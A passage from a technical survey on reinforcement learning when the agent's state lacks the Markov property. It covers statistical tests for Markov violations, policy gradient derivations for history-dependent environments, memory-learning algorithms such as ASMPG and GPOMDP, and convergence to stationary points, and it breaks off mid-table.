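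| Hours of history | p-value, Shi and colleagues | p-value, Zhou and colleagues | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −90.82 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.010 | −57.53 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.030 | −63.77 |
| 4 | 0.068 | 0.240 | −52.57 |

Shi and colleagues used a threshold of 0.01 and selected a length of four hours, which also gave the best policy of the ten lengths they tried. The newer test selects the same length at a threshold of 0.05, but at 0.01 it would have selected three hours or fewer.

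The returns are clearer evidence for using more than one hour than for using exactly four. The second hour accounts for 33 of the 38 points gained. Three hours did worse than two, and eight hours, at −54.85, did almost as well as four. The returns are estimates from the records of six people, none of whom was treated with the learned policies.

### False alarms and missed violations

The random-forest test can raise many false alarms. Zhou and colleagues adapted it to time series without actions and simulated series in which three past values were exactly enough. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, it rejected the correct length of three in up to 93% of runs, while the neural version rejected it in 4% to 7%. Shi, the lead author of the original test, considers the newer p-values for the diabetes data more reliable, according to the survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning*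 (Shi, 2025).

With short records, the procedure tends to make the opposite error and select too short a history, because it stops at the first length it cannot reject. In one of the simulated series, the neural version rejected a history of two past values as too short in 99% of runs with 1,500 steps, but in only 26% of runs with 500.

*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that no test can avoid such errors without assumptions about the data when the conditioning variable, here the current observation, is continuous. If a test keeps its false-alarm rate below 5% for every continuous distribution that satisfies the independence condition, it detects any given violation at most 5% of the time. Intuitively, the current reading might contain the previous one in its distant decimal places, where no realistic amount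 of data would reveal it. The forward-backward test avoids this limit by assuming that its models learn the true predictions fast enough. The theorem does not apply when the sets of observations and actions are finite, because a test can then examine each combination separately.

The forward-backward test also misses some violations however much data it has. Suppose each observation contains a fresh coin flip $C_t = \pm 1$ and a signal $M_t = \pm 1$, and that $M_{t+1} = C_t M_{t-1}$. The previous signal and the current coin determine the next signal, but given the current observation alone, both values of the next signal are equally likely. Because $M_{t+1}$ equals $M_{t-1}$ when $C_t = 1$ and has the opposite sign when $C_t = -1$, the products of errors average to zero at every gap. Zhou and colleagues describe a version that would detect all violations, but they found it less powerful in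 their experiments.

### A score from causal discovery

A p-value does not measure how severe a violation is. Mysore (2025), in *Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a score for this, based on a causal-discovery method called PCMCI. The method looks for links between variables at different times by computing partial correlations, which are the linear correlations that remain after accounting for other variables. With $N$ variables, let $r_{ijk}$ be the partial correlation between variables $i$ and $j$ at a lag of $k$ steps, and $p_{ijk}$ its p-value. The score adds up the links with $p_{ijk} \le 0.05$ at lags of two to five steps:

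$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\sum_{k=2}^{5} (k-1)\,|r_{ijk}|\,(-\ln p_{ijk})}{N^2 \sum_{k=2}^{5}(k-1)}.$$

One difficulty is that p-values shrink as data accumulate, even when the dependence stays the same. For example, a partial correlation of 0.1 adds about 1.8 times as much to the score with 2,000 steps as with 1,000.

Mysore tested the score on three simulated control tasks. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, removing the pole's angle or angular velocity from the observation raised the score and sharply reduced the reward. Noise correlated over time had the same effects. Independent noise also reduced the reward, but the score stayed near zero. Mysore concludes that such noise often leaves the Markov property intact. But the Kalman filter example shows that with independent sensor noise, every past reading helps to predict the next. The score therefore more likely missed a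 real violation.

A given score also doesn't correspond to a fixed loss of reward across tasks. In CartPole, rewards were below 100 out of 500 when scores were 0.7 to 0.9. In Acrobot, a task with a two-jointed swinging arm, rewards were nearly optimal when scores were 0.5 to 0.6.

### A score from prediction errors

Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, replaces the partial correlations with a direct comparison of predictions. A random forest first predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. Two ridge regressions, which are linear regressions that penalize large coefficients, then try to predict the forest's errors. One uses only current data, and the other also uses the two previous observations and actions. If their mean squared errors on held-out data are $E_{\text{now}}$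 and $E_{\text{hist}}$, the score is

$$\frac{E_{\text{now}} - E_{\text{hist}}}{E_{\text{now}}},$$

with negative values set to zero. With perfectly fitted models, the drone example would score 0.52.

The experiment covered six simulated environments and three learning algorithms: PPO, A2C and soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC ran only in the four environments with continuous actions, which left 16 pairs of environment and algorithm. With six noise levels and ten random seeds, this made 960 runs. The noise followed $z_t = \alpha z_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, with $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.9. Mysore tested detection by training policies on clean observations and adding noise to their recorded runs afterwards, and measured the effect on reward by training new policies with the noise present.

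| Environment | Numbers per observation | Score rose with $\alpha$ | Score fell | No clear trend | Reward fell significantly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Hopper | 11 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 of 2 |
| CartPole | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 2 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | | 7 | 8 | 1 | 13 of 16 |

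The score moved the wrong way in half the pairs. Mysore attributes this to the random forest, which can predict part of the next noise value from the current reading when a trained policy moves so regularly that the noise stands out. The forest's errors then contain little for the history regression to explain. Mysore expects this mainly when few variables are observed, but CartPole has only four and showed the right trend, while two of the three Hopper pairs did not.

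Another possible explanation is that the violation itself shrank. Suppose a hidden quantity keeps 90% of its value at each step, the sensor noise keeps a fraction $\alpha$ of its value, and both receive independent shocks of equal variance. Adding the previous reading to the predictor reduces the squared prediction error by 4.6% at $\alpha = 0.1$ and by 0.6% at $\alpha = 0.5$. At $\alpha = 0.9$ it doesn't help, because the reading follows $y_{t+1} = 0.9 y_t + \text{noise}$, which is Markov. More strongly correlated noise therefore does not always make the violation larger, so a falling score can be correct.

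The losses in reward are also hard to attribute. SAC's reward on HalfCheetah fell from 8,920 with clean observations to −42 at $\alpha = 0.9$. But at that $\alpha$ the noise has 5.3 times the variance of independent noise with the same shocks, so part of the loss may come from the amount of noise rather than its correlation, as Mysore acknowledges.

In a final experiment, Mysore used the score to choose a policy for CartPole. With both velocities hidden, the score was 0.42, and a memoryless policy trained with PPO earned 43 out of 500. A policy that also received the two previous observations earned 500. With all four variables visible, the score was 0 and both policies earned 500. Using the score to decide when to add history would give the best result in both cases, but so would always adding it. This suggests that the score would be more useful where extra inputs make learning harder.

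### What the data can tell apart

The results of both kinds of test depend on the policy that generated the data. In the same CartPole experiment with hidden velocities, data from a random policy gave a score of only 0.002.

Sometimes no analysis of the data can reveal the violation. In Murjani and Patel's T-maze, an agent that always waits sees only independent coin flips. Its data really are Markov, although the maze is not. Let $w$ and $w'$ be the prior probabilities of two models $M$ and $M'$, and $L_M(h)$ and $L_{M'}(h)$ the probabilities that they give the observations in a history $h$. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing $h$ are

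$$\frac{w}{w'} \cdot \frac{L_M(h)}{L_{M'}(h)}.$$

If the two probabilities are equal for every history the policy can produce, the odds never change. Odds of 3 to 1 in favour of a model without memory will still be 3 to 1 after a million runs.

Murjani and Patel prove exactly when this happens for regular decision processes. After both models process the same history, each is in some state. The data can distinguish the models if and only if the policy has a positive probability of reaching a pair of states and then taking an action for which the models give the next observation different probabilities. The proof uses the fact that a history's probability is a product with one factor per step. All the factors match until the first such action, when at least one possible observation has different probabilities under the two models, so the products differ.

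If the same actions are possible after every history, Murjani and Patel's algorithm can check this condition by searching the reachable pairs of states. In their experiments, it searched a million pairs in under five seconds. If other actions are allowed, the same search finds the shortest experiment that would distinguish the models. But the algorithm needs two fully specified models with finitely many observations, so it cannot show that a dataset rules out every possible form of memory.

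Random exploration is unlikely to reveal long dependence. In one test problem, the informative action is at the end of a corridor, and a random policy completes a sequence of $d$ correct actions with probability of about $2^{-d}$, or 1 in 256 at $d = 8$. Five runs of the designed experiment multiplied the odds in favour of the true model by a geometric mean of about 1,000, compared with 1.15 for five runs of random exploration.

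A test may miss a long dependence in the data because it doesn't use observations from far enough back. Mysore's 2026 score uses two earlier steps, and the forward-backward test with the settings above compares observations at most ten steps apart. Rare effects are also hard to detect, because the tests average over all the data. An effect that appears in one step out of 100 is 100 times smaller in the average than if it appeared at every step, so detecting it takes roughly 10,000 times as much data.

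### Violations that do not matter for control

A test of the next observation can also reject a state that is adequate for control. If the television in the robot's camera image shows a film, earlier frames help predict the next one, but the robot gains nothing by remembering them. An information state must be sufficient to predict the reward and the next agent state, so testing whether history improves those two predictions would be closer to what control requires. Even then, rejection would not imply a large loss, because with enough data a test can detect a violation too small to change any of the agent's actions.

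## The policy gradient when the environment depends on history

If a test shows that a state lacks the Markov property, an agent can still base its policy on that state and try to improve the policy by trial and error. Policy gradient methods are well suited to this because their basic formula holds in any environment, including one where the next observation depends on the entire history. Only versions of the formula that assign a value to each state use the Markov property.

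### A gradient from whole trajectories

Consider an episode of $T$ steps, and call its full record of observations and actions a trajectory, $\tau = (Y_1, A_1, \dots, Y_T, A_T)$. Under a policy with parameters $\theta$, its probability is

$$P_\theta(\tau) = P(Y_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(A_t \mid H_t)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}p(Y_{t+1} \mid H_t, A_t).$$

The expected return is $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,G(\tau)$, where $G(\tau)$ is the return of the trajectory. Changing $\theta$ changes how likely each trajectory is but not what it earns. Since $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$,

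$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,G(\tau)\,\nabla\log P_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[G(\tau)\,\nabla\log P_\theta(\tau)\right].$$

The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log P_\theta(\tau) = \log P(Y_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log p(Y_{t+1} \mid H_t, A_t) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(A_t \mid H_t).$$

Only the policy terms contain $\theta$. The environment terms may depend on the history in any way at all, but their derivatives are zero. This leaves

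$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[G(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(A_t \mid H_t)\right].$$

To estimate the gradient without a model of the environment, the agent runs its policy, observes the return and multiplies it by the sum of the derivatives of the log-probabilities of its actions. Statisticians call $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ the *score*, so the method is called the score-function estimator. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2001) dates it to the 1960s. Ronald Williams applied it to reinforcement learning in his 1992 algorithm REINFORCE, which also covered episodic POMDPs.

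In a POMDP, the environment's part of the product splits further into separate factors for the hidden state's transitions, the sensor and the reward (Azizzadenesheli, Yue and Anandkumar, 2018, *Policy Gradient in Partially Observable Environments*). All of these factors vanish from the gradient in the same way.

The derivation requires that the environment's response to a given history not depend on $\theta$. An opponent that learns during an episode meets this condition if it discards what it learned before the next episode. If it keeps what it learned, the formula gives the right gradient against the current opponent, but the return the agent is trying to increase changes between episodes.

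### Why earlier rewards drop out

The formula multiplies each action's score by the whole return, including rewards that the agent earned before it took the action. Those rewards contribute only noise. Given the history, the expected score is zero, because probabilities always add up to 1:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid H_t)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a \mid H_t) = \nabla\sum_a\pi_\theta(a \mid H_t) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

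A reward from before step $t$ is already settled when the agent draws $A_t$, so its product with the score also averages to zero. Removing those products gives

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}G_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(A_t \mid H_t)\right],$$

where $G_t$ is the discounted return from step $t$ onwards. By the same argument, the agent may subtract from $G_t$ any number that depends only on the history up to that point. Such a *baseline* can reduce the noise, and even a poor one introduces no bias.

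We can check both formulas on the first two steps of the switching problem, where the agent earns $+1$ for changing its action and $-1$ for repeating it. Let a memoryless policy choose A with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The score is $1-p$ for A and $-p$ for B. At $p = 1/2$, all four trajectories are equally likely.

| Actions | Rewards | Return | Estimate from whole return | Estimate without earlier rewards |
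|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | $+1, -1$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| A, B | $+1, +1$ | 1.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, A | $-1, +1$ | −0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, B | $-1, -1$ | −1.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Average | | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both estimates average 0.5, the true derivative, even though the second reward depends on the first action, which the policy cannot condition on. Dropping earlier rewards reduces the variance from 0.655 to 0.405.

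### Where the usual theorem needs a Markov state

Textbooks usually give the policy gradient theorem in another form:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_s d(s)\sum_a Q^{\pi}(s,a)\,\nabla\pi_\theta(a \mid s), \qquad d(s) = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}P(S_t = s).$$

Here $d(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$, with later visits discounted. The standard proof differentiates the Bellman equation for the value of a state, then repeatedly substitutes the same expression for the gradient of the next state's value. This uses the Markov property in two places. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ must not depend on how the agent reached $s$, and the expected visits to each state must be calculable from the expected visits to the states before it. *QPLEX Decision Processes* (2026) writes out the recursion for these visits in the textbook theorem, after adding the time step to the state.

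If we replace $s$ with an agent state $z$ that lacks the Markov property, the expected return after $z$ and $a$ can depend on the history that led to $z$. We can still define $\bar Q(z,a)$ as the average of $Q^\pi(h,a)$ over all histories $h$ that lead to $z$, weighted by their discounted visits. The policy gradient formula remains exact with this $\bar Q$, because the policy chooses actions with the same probabilities after each of those histories. But $\bar Q$ does not in general satisfy a Bellman equation in $z$, so a critic that learns by bootstrapping can converge to a different function and bias the gradient.

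Azizzadenesheli and colleagues deal with this for memoryless policies by changing what the critic evaluates. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average choice. In an MDP it depends on one state and action, but the advantage they define for POMDPs depends on three consecutive events.

### The formula over hidden state and agent state

In a POMDP there is another way to recover a Markov state, at least on paper. The agent state alone may not be Markov, but the pair $(S_t, Z_t)$ of hidden state and agent state always is. The policy draws the action using $Z_t$. The hidden state and the action then set the probabilities of the next hidden state and observation, and the observation updates the agent state. Nothing in this chain uses earlier history. The textbook theorem therefore applies to the pair, and Sinha and Mahajan write it as

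$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_{s,z,a}d(s,z,a)\,Q^\pi(s,z,a)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a \mid z),$$

where $d(s,z,a)$ is the discounted number of times that the three occur together. The values depend on the hidden state, but the policy does not.

An agent learning in the real world cannot use the formula directly because it never observes $S_t$, but in a simulator the hidden state is available during training. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, show that if a critic receives both the hidden state and the agent state, the correct values are the only solution to its Bellman equation. If the critic receives only the agent state, its Bellman equation still has a unique solution, but that solution generally differs from the correct values.

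Many agents use a recurrent neural network as their memory. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, prove that a critic can reuse this network's internal activations, together with the environment's hidden state, instead of processing the history with a second network. This works because earlier events can affect the policy's future actions only through its memory.

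### The return curve of the switching problem

In the full switching problem, a memoryless policy that chooses A with probability $p$ has a return that we can write down exactly. Let $x = 2p-1$. B counts as the action before the first step, so the first reward is $+1$ with probability $p$ and averages $x$. At each later step, the agent's last two choices are independent and differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which makes the average reward $-x^2$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounts on those later steps add up to 9, so

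$$J = x - 9x^2.$$

The return rises from $-10$ at $p = 0$ to a single peak and falls to $-8$ at $p = 1$. The derivative $1 - 18x$ is zero at $x = 1/18$, which corresponds to $p = 19/36$. Gradient ascent stops there with a return of $1/36$, whereas an agent that remembers its last action gets 10.

The formula over hidden and agent state shows why ascent stops so low. Here the hidden state is the last action, and the agent state is always the same. At $p = 19/36$, choosing B after an A is worth 2.1 more than choosing A again, and choosing A after a B is worth 1.9 more than choosing B again. Switching is better in both cases, but a memoryless policy has only one probability to adjust. The discounted visits are 4.75 after an A and 5.25 after a B, so the case for more A exactly balances the case for more B:

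$$5.25 \times 1.9 - 4.75 \times 2.1 = 0.$$

A more accurate gradient would not help, because the gradient is already correct and this is the best memoryless policy that stays the same over time. Sinha and Mahajan plot a similar curve for a POMDP with three hidden states, two actions and no observations. There, the best policy chooses one of the actions with probability about 0.39.

### Learning what to remember

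The gradient can also train the memory. Kar and colleagues let the agent choose its next memory at random, just as it chooses its actions. At each step, it draws an agent state from $\nu_\theta(Z_t \mid Z_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, Y_t)$ and then an action from $\pi_\theta(A_t \mid Z_t)$. The probability of a trajectory gains one factor for every memory update, and its logarithm gains one term. The environment responds to the actions and not to the memory, so its terms vanish as before. For an episode without discounting, the theorem is

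$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\sum_{k=t}^{T}R_k\right)\Big(\nabla\log\nu_\theta(Z_t \mid Z_{t-1},A_{t-1},Y_t) + \nabla\log\pi_\theta(A_t \mid Z_t)\Big)\right].$$

Their algorithm, Agent State-Markov Policy Gradient (ASMPG), follows directly:

1. Run the current policy for one episode, drawing a memory and then an action at each step, and record the rewards.
2. For each step, add up the rewards from that step to the end.
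3. Multiply each sum by the score of the memory update plus the score of the action, and add the results over the episode to get $\hat g$.
4. Change the parameters to $\theta + \alpha\hat g$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size, and repeat.

The memory and the policy can be two separate neural networks. Both learn from the same rewards, and neither has to predict observations. The robot whose camera image includes a television earns no more reward by remembering the film, so training puts no systematic pressure on it to do so.

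If the task never ends, the memory update and the policy stay the same over time, and the gradient is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}G_t\Big(\nabla\log\nu_\theta(Z_t \mid Z_{t-1},A_{t-1},Y_t) + \nabla\log\pi_\theta(A_t \mid Z_t)\Big)\right].$$

This version also assumes bounded rewards and bounded scores, so that the infinite sum converges. In practice, the agent stops each run once the remaining discounted rewards are negligible. In the switching problem, all rewards after step 66 together contribute less than 0.01 to the return.

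Both versions require that the set of possible memories and actions not depend on $\theta$. A recurrent network with a deterministic update fails this condition, because changing its weights changes the next memory. But its memory is a deterministic function of the history and the weights, so the original formula with $\pi_\theta(A_t \mid H_t)$ applies, and the training algorithm differentiates through the network.

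Suppose an agent in the switching problem has one bit of memory. With probability $q$ it records its last action correctly, and otherwise it records the other one. It then chooses the opposite of the recorded action with probability $u$. It switches if it does both or neither of these, so the return is

$$J = 10(2q-1)(2u-1).$$

At $q = u = 0.6$ the return is 0.4, and the derivatives with respect to $q$ and $u$ are both 4. Gradient ascent therefore increases both probabilities, and the return approaches 10 as they approach 1. At $q = u = 0.5$, both derivatives are zero, because improving the records doesn't help while the policy ignores them, and reading the records doesn't help while they are random.

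### Why there is no actor-critic version yet

ASMPG uses observed returns, which are noisy. An actor-critic version would replace $G_t$ with a critic's estimate of the expected return. Kar and colleagues prove that the gradient remains exact if the true expected return replaces $G_t$, but this quantity has the form

$$Q_t(Y_1,\dots,Y_t,\,A_1,\dots,A_t,\,Z_t).$$

This function depends on the whole history because the environment does. It also depends on the current memory, because two agents with the same observations and actions may have drawn different memories and will then act differently. Because the number of histories grows exponentially, Kar and colleagues know of no efficient way to estimate such a function in general, and they leave the actor-critic version to future work.

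In a simulated POMDP, giving the critic the hidden state avoids this difficulty, but a non-Markovian decision process may have no hidden state smaller than the history.

### GPOMDP and its one parameter

Gradient ascent without a Markov state is much older than ASMPG. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2000) introduced GPOMDP, an algorithm for tasks that do not divide into episodes. Earlier methods with convergence proofs needed the process to return to a recognizable state, where they could start a new estimate, but an agent that cannot see the hidden state may not know when this happens.

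GPOMDP instead estimates the gradient of the long-run average reward from one continuous run. It keeps a fading sum of past scores, called an *eligibility trace*, and averages its product with the reward:

$$e_t = \beta e_{t-1} + \nabla\log\pi_\theta(A_t \mid Y_t), \qquad \Delta_t = \Delta_{t-1} + \frac{1}{t}\left(R_t e_t - \Delta_{t-1}\right).$$

The parameter $\beta$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly an action's credit for later rewards fades. The algorithm stores only two numbers per policy parameter. As the run gets longer, $\Delta_t$ converges to an approximate gradient whose error is at most $C\tau(1-\beta)$, where $C$ is a constant and $\tau$ is the *mixing time*, roughly the number of steps before the starting state stops mattering. Setting $\beta$ close to 1 reduces this bias, but the number of steps that guarantees a given precision grows in proportion to $\tau/(1-\beta)^2$,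 because a long trace also contains the scores of actions that had nothing to do with the reward.

This trade-off can be calculated exactly for the switching problem. The long-run average reward is $-x^2$. Each reward depends on the last two actions, which contribute half of the gradient each. GPOMDP gives the newest action full weight and the previous action weight $\beta$, so its expected estimate is $(1+\beta)/2$ times the true gradient. Older actions add only noise. The table gives the variance at $p = 1/2$ for long runs of equal length.

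| $\beta$ | Share of the true gradient | Variance, relative to $\beta = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 7.1 |
| 0.99 | 99.5% | 52 |

With only one policy parameter, the estimate at $\beta = 0$ points in the right direction but is too small, so $\beta = 0$ would be a good choice unless an action's main effect comes later. If a reward arrives ten steps after the action that earned it, $\beta = 0$ gives the action no credit, and $\beta = 0.9$ gives it 35% of the correct amount.

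### Internal-state controllers

GPOMDP's policy can use only the information its designer includes in the observation. Aberdeen and Baxter (2002), in *Scaling Internal-State Policy-Gradient Methods for POMDPs*, added a memory with finitely many internal states. The agent samples its next internal state given the current one and the observation, then samples an action. Their algorithm, IState-GPOMDP, keeps one eligibility trace for the memory's parameters and another for the policy's. It is close to ASMPG in this respect. Kar and colleagues' main advance is proving the gradient formula without assuming a hidden Markov state. They also let the memory update depend on the last action.

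Aberdeen and Baxter found that such controllers often failed to learn when they started from nearly uniform probabilities. They proved that the gradient for the memory's parameters is exactly zero if the next internal state does not depend on the current one and the actions do not depend on the internal state. The same is true of the one-bit agent at $q = u = 0.5$. As a remedy, they let each internal state lead to only a few others, chosen at random before training. Different histories then tend to produce different internal states from the start, so the internal state carries information that the policy can use.

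They tested this on the Heaven/Hell problem. The agent has to visit a signpost, remember which way it pointed, and turn left or right at a later junction. Rewards arrive up to 11 steps after the actions that matter. The controller had 20 internal states, though three are enough in theory. When each internal state led to only three others, eight of ten runs reached more than half of the best possible average reward, and some reached the maximum. When all transitions were allowed, every run failed.

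The successful runs needed ten million steps for each gradient estimate and took about three hours on 94 processors. Aberdeen and Baxter also wrote an algorithm that is given the transition probabilities and calculates the gradient from the pairs of hidden and internal state, without sampling. It reached the same level in all ten runs, in 34 seconds on one desktop computer, which is roughly 10,000 times less computation after allowing for the difference in processors. Most of the computation in the sampled runs was therefore due to not having the model, rather than to the memory.

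### Why long memory makes the gradient noisier

A gradient estimate from a whole episode multiplies the return by a sum of $T$ scores. The variance of that sum grows in proportion to $T$. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the variance of the estimate therefore grows at most in proportion to $T$ if the total reward lies between 0 and 1. If instead every step can earn up to 1, the return can reach $T$, and the bound grows as $T^3$.

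*Sample Efficient Policy Gradient Methods with Recursive Variance Reduction* and other work rely on discounting when they describe the variance as independent of the episode's length once earlier rewards are dropped. The variance bound in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) is proportional to $(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)^3$. It stays finite as the episode length $T$ grows, but raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies its limit by 1,000. Tasks that need long memory also need $\gamma$ close to 1, because otherwise the reward for remembering hardly counts.

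Wei and colleagues measured the effect of episode length in Pendulum, a simulated task with a fully observed state. They compared PPO, using a critic with heavy bootstrapping, with a method without a critic that compares the returns of several runs from the same start. With episodes of 5 steps, the method without a critic outperformed PPO even with the smallest batch, 4 runs per update. With 25 steps it needed 256 runs per update to outperform PPO, and with 200 steps it needed 65,536.

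Random memory updates add noise to the gradient estimate and also shrink the gradient itself. Suppose an agent sees a signal, stores it as one bit and must act on it $L$ steps later. The reward is $+1$ if the action is right and $-1$ if it is wrong. At each step, the memory keeps the bit with probability $q$ and flips it otherwise. The expected reward is $(2q-1)^L$, and its derivative with respect to $q$ is $2L(2q-1)^{L-1}$. At $q = 0.75$, the derivative is 0.625 for $L = 5$ but only 0.039 for $L = 10$, while the variance of an estimate from one run doubles from 26 to 53. The agent needs about 67 runs to make the standard error as small as the derivative when $L = 5$, and about 35,000 when $L = 10$.

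Aberdeen and Baxter's remedy, Exp-GPOMDP, is to calculate the probability of each internal state instead of drawing one. In the one-bit example, this leaves the final action as the only random choice, and a single run gives the derivative to within 0.1% at $L = 10$. The gain is smaller when the agent makes many other random choices. In a robot navigation task with 20 internal states, Exp-GPOMDP earned an average reward of 2.26 per 100 steps, compared with 2.15 for IState-GPOMDP and 1.35 for a memoryless policy. It also took about 30 times as long as IState-GPOMDP to reach a reward of 2, because it updates every internal state's probability at each step.

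A recurrent network can also update its memory deterministically instead of sampling it, but the effect of an early signal can still fade as later observations arrive. *Recurrent Natural Policy Gradient for POMDPs* (2024) proves that a policy gradient method with large recurrent networks gets close to the best return in problems that need only short-term memory.

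## What gradient ascent converges to without a Markov state

The policy gradient is correct in any environment, but gradient ascent guarantees only that the gradient eventually goes to zero. In an MDP, this is often enough to find the best policy. Without a Markov state, gradient ascent can stop at a policy that gets almost no reward, even when the agent has all the memory it needs.

### The guarantee that survives

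A *stationary point* is a setting of the parameters at which the gradient is zero. Kar and colleagues prove that ASMPG, their algorithm for training memory and policy together, approaches such points in any non-Markovian decision process with bounded rewards. They assume that the score has length at most $G$ and that its derivative has size at most $M$. If the agent draws its memory and action together from a table of softmax probabilities, $G = \sqrt2$ and $M = 1$.

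The proof first shows that the return is *smooth*, which means that the gradient cannot change faster than some rate $\beta$ as the parameters move. For episodes of $T$ steps with rewards between $-r$ and $r$,

$$\beta = \frac{r\,T(T+1)}{6}\left(3M + G^2(2T+1)\right).$$

This comes from differentiating the gradient formula once more. Changing the parameters alters the scores, the agent's later returns, and the probability of each history, and the proof bounds these three effects separately. As with the gradient formula, it does not matter how the environment depends on the history.

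Smoothness limits how far a step can fall short of what the slope promises. Let $g$ be the true gradient and $\hat g$ its estimate from one episode. A step of size $\alpha$ raises the expected return by at least

$$\alpha\|g\|^2 - \frac{\beta\alpha^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2.$$

The estimate is never longer than $C/2$, where $C = r\,G\,T(T+1)$. Over $K$ episodes, the total gain cannot exceed $\Delta$, the gap between the starting return and the highest return the parameters allow. Adding up the steps therefore gives

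$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\|g_k\|^2 \le \frac{\Delta}{\alpha K} + \frac{\beta C^2\alpha}{8}.$$

Reducing the step size increases the first term and decreases the second. For large $K$, the best step size gives a bound of $C\sqrt{\beta\Delta/(2K)}$. Since $C$ grows as $T^2$ and $\beta$ as $T^3$, the bound scales as $T^{3.5}/\sqrt K$ for a fixed $\Delta$.

With 10-step episodes, rewards within $\pm1$ and a gap of 20, the largest possible, $\beta$ is 825 and $C$ is about 156. Kar and colleagues also give a bound that holds with high probability, whose leading term is $5C\sqrt{\beta\Delta/K}$, or about $100{,}000/\sqrt K$. Bringing this term down to 1 takes about $10^{10}$ episodes, with a step size of about $10^{-8}$. The bound on the expected value takes about $2 \times 10^8$ episodes to reach 1. Doubling the length of the episodes multiplies both episode counts by about $2^7 = 128$.

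These are worst-case figures. Kar and colleagues trained for only a million environment steps in their experiments, using an adaptive optimizer that the theorem does not cover.

A policy with a small gradient can still have a poor return. In the switching problem, where the agent earns $+1$ for changing its action and $-1$ for repeating it, a memoryless softmax policy that chooses B 99.9% of the time has a gradient of only 0.038. Its return is $-9.96$, close to the worst possible return of $-10$. The gradient is small because softmax probabilities near 0 or 1 barely respond to changes in their parameters.

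If the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, such as $1/k$, the gradient converges to zero with probability 1, but the theorem gives no guarantee about the return at that point.

### Why stationary points are optimal in an MDP

In an MDP where the policy has a separate probability for every state and action, a stronger result called *gradient domination* holds. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (Cen and Chi, 2023) presents it as the key to global convergence.

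Let $A^\pi(s,a)$ be the advantage of an action under policy $\pi$, and $d^\pi(s)$ the discounted number of visits to state $s$. The best policy $\pi^*$ beats $\pi$ by

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \sum_s d^{\pi^*}(s)\sum_a \pi^*(a \mid s)\,A^\pi(s,a).$$

In each state, the inner sum is at most the largest advantage, which is never negative. We can therefore replace the visits of $\pi^*$ with those of $\pi$ if we multiply by the largest ratio between them:

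$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le \max_s\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s)}{d^\pi(s)}\;\sum_s d^\pi(s)\max_a A^\pi(s,a).$$

The last sum is the slope of the return as the policy moves straight towards the one that takes the best action in every state. If no direction increases the return, the slope is zero and so is the gap. The argument holds only if $\pi$ visits every state that $\pi^*$ visits. Cen and Chi ensure this by letting episodes start in any state.

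Convergence can still be slow. Ascent on softmax parameters always reaches the best policy in such an MDP if the gradients are exact, but Cen and Chi cite MDPs in which the number of steps is more than exponential in $1/(1-\gamma)$. *Natural* policy gradient, which rescales each step to account for how strongly the parameters affect the action probabilities, avoids this. After $n$ steps of size $\eta$ with $m$ actions, its gap is at most

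$$\frac1n\left(\frac{\log m}{\eta} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right),$$

however many states there are.

### The step that fails under aliasing

When hidden states share an agent state, the identity for $J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)$ still holds over pairs of hidden state $s$ and agent state $z$, but the agent cannot choose a separate action for each $s$. At a stationary point, the advantages within one agent state may be positive in some hidden states and negative in others, and cancel only when weighted by how often $\pi$ visits each state. They may not cancel under another policy's visit frequencies, so the step that replaces one policy's frequencies with another's fails.

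A small game from Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, makes this concrete. Two players choose at the same time and share the reward:

| | Second player: A | Second player: B |
|---|---|---|
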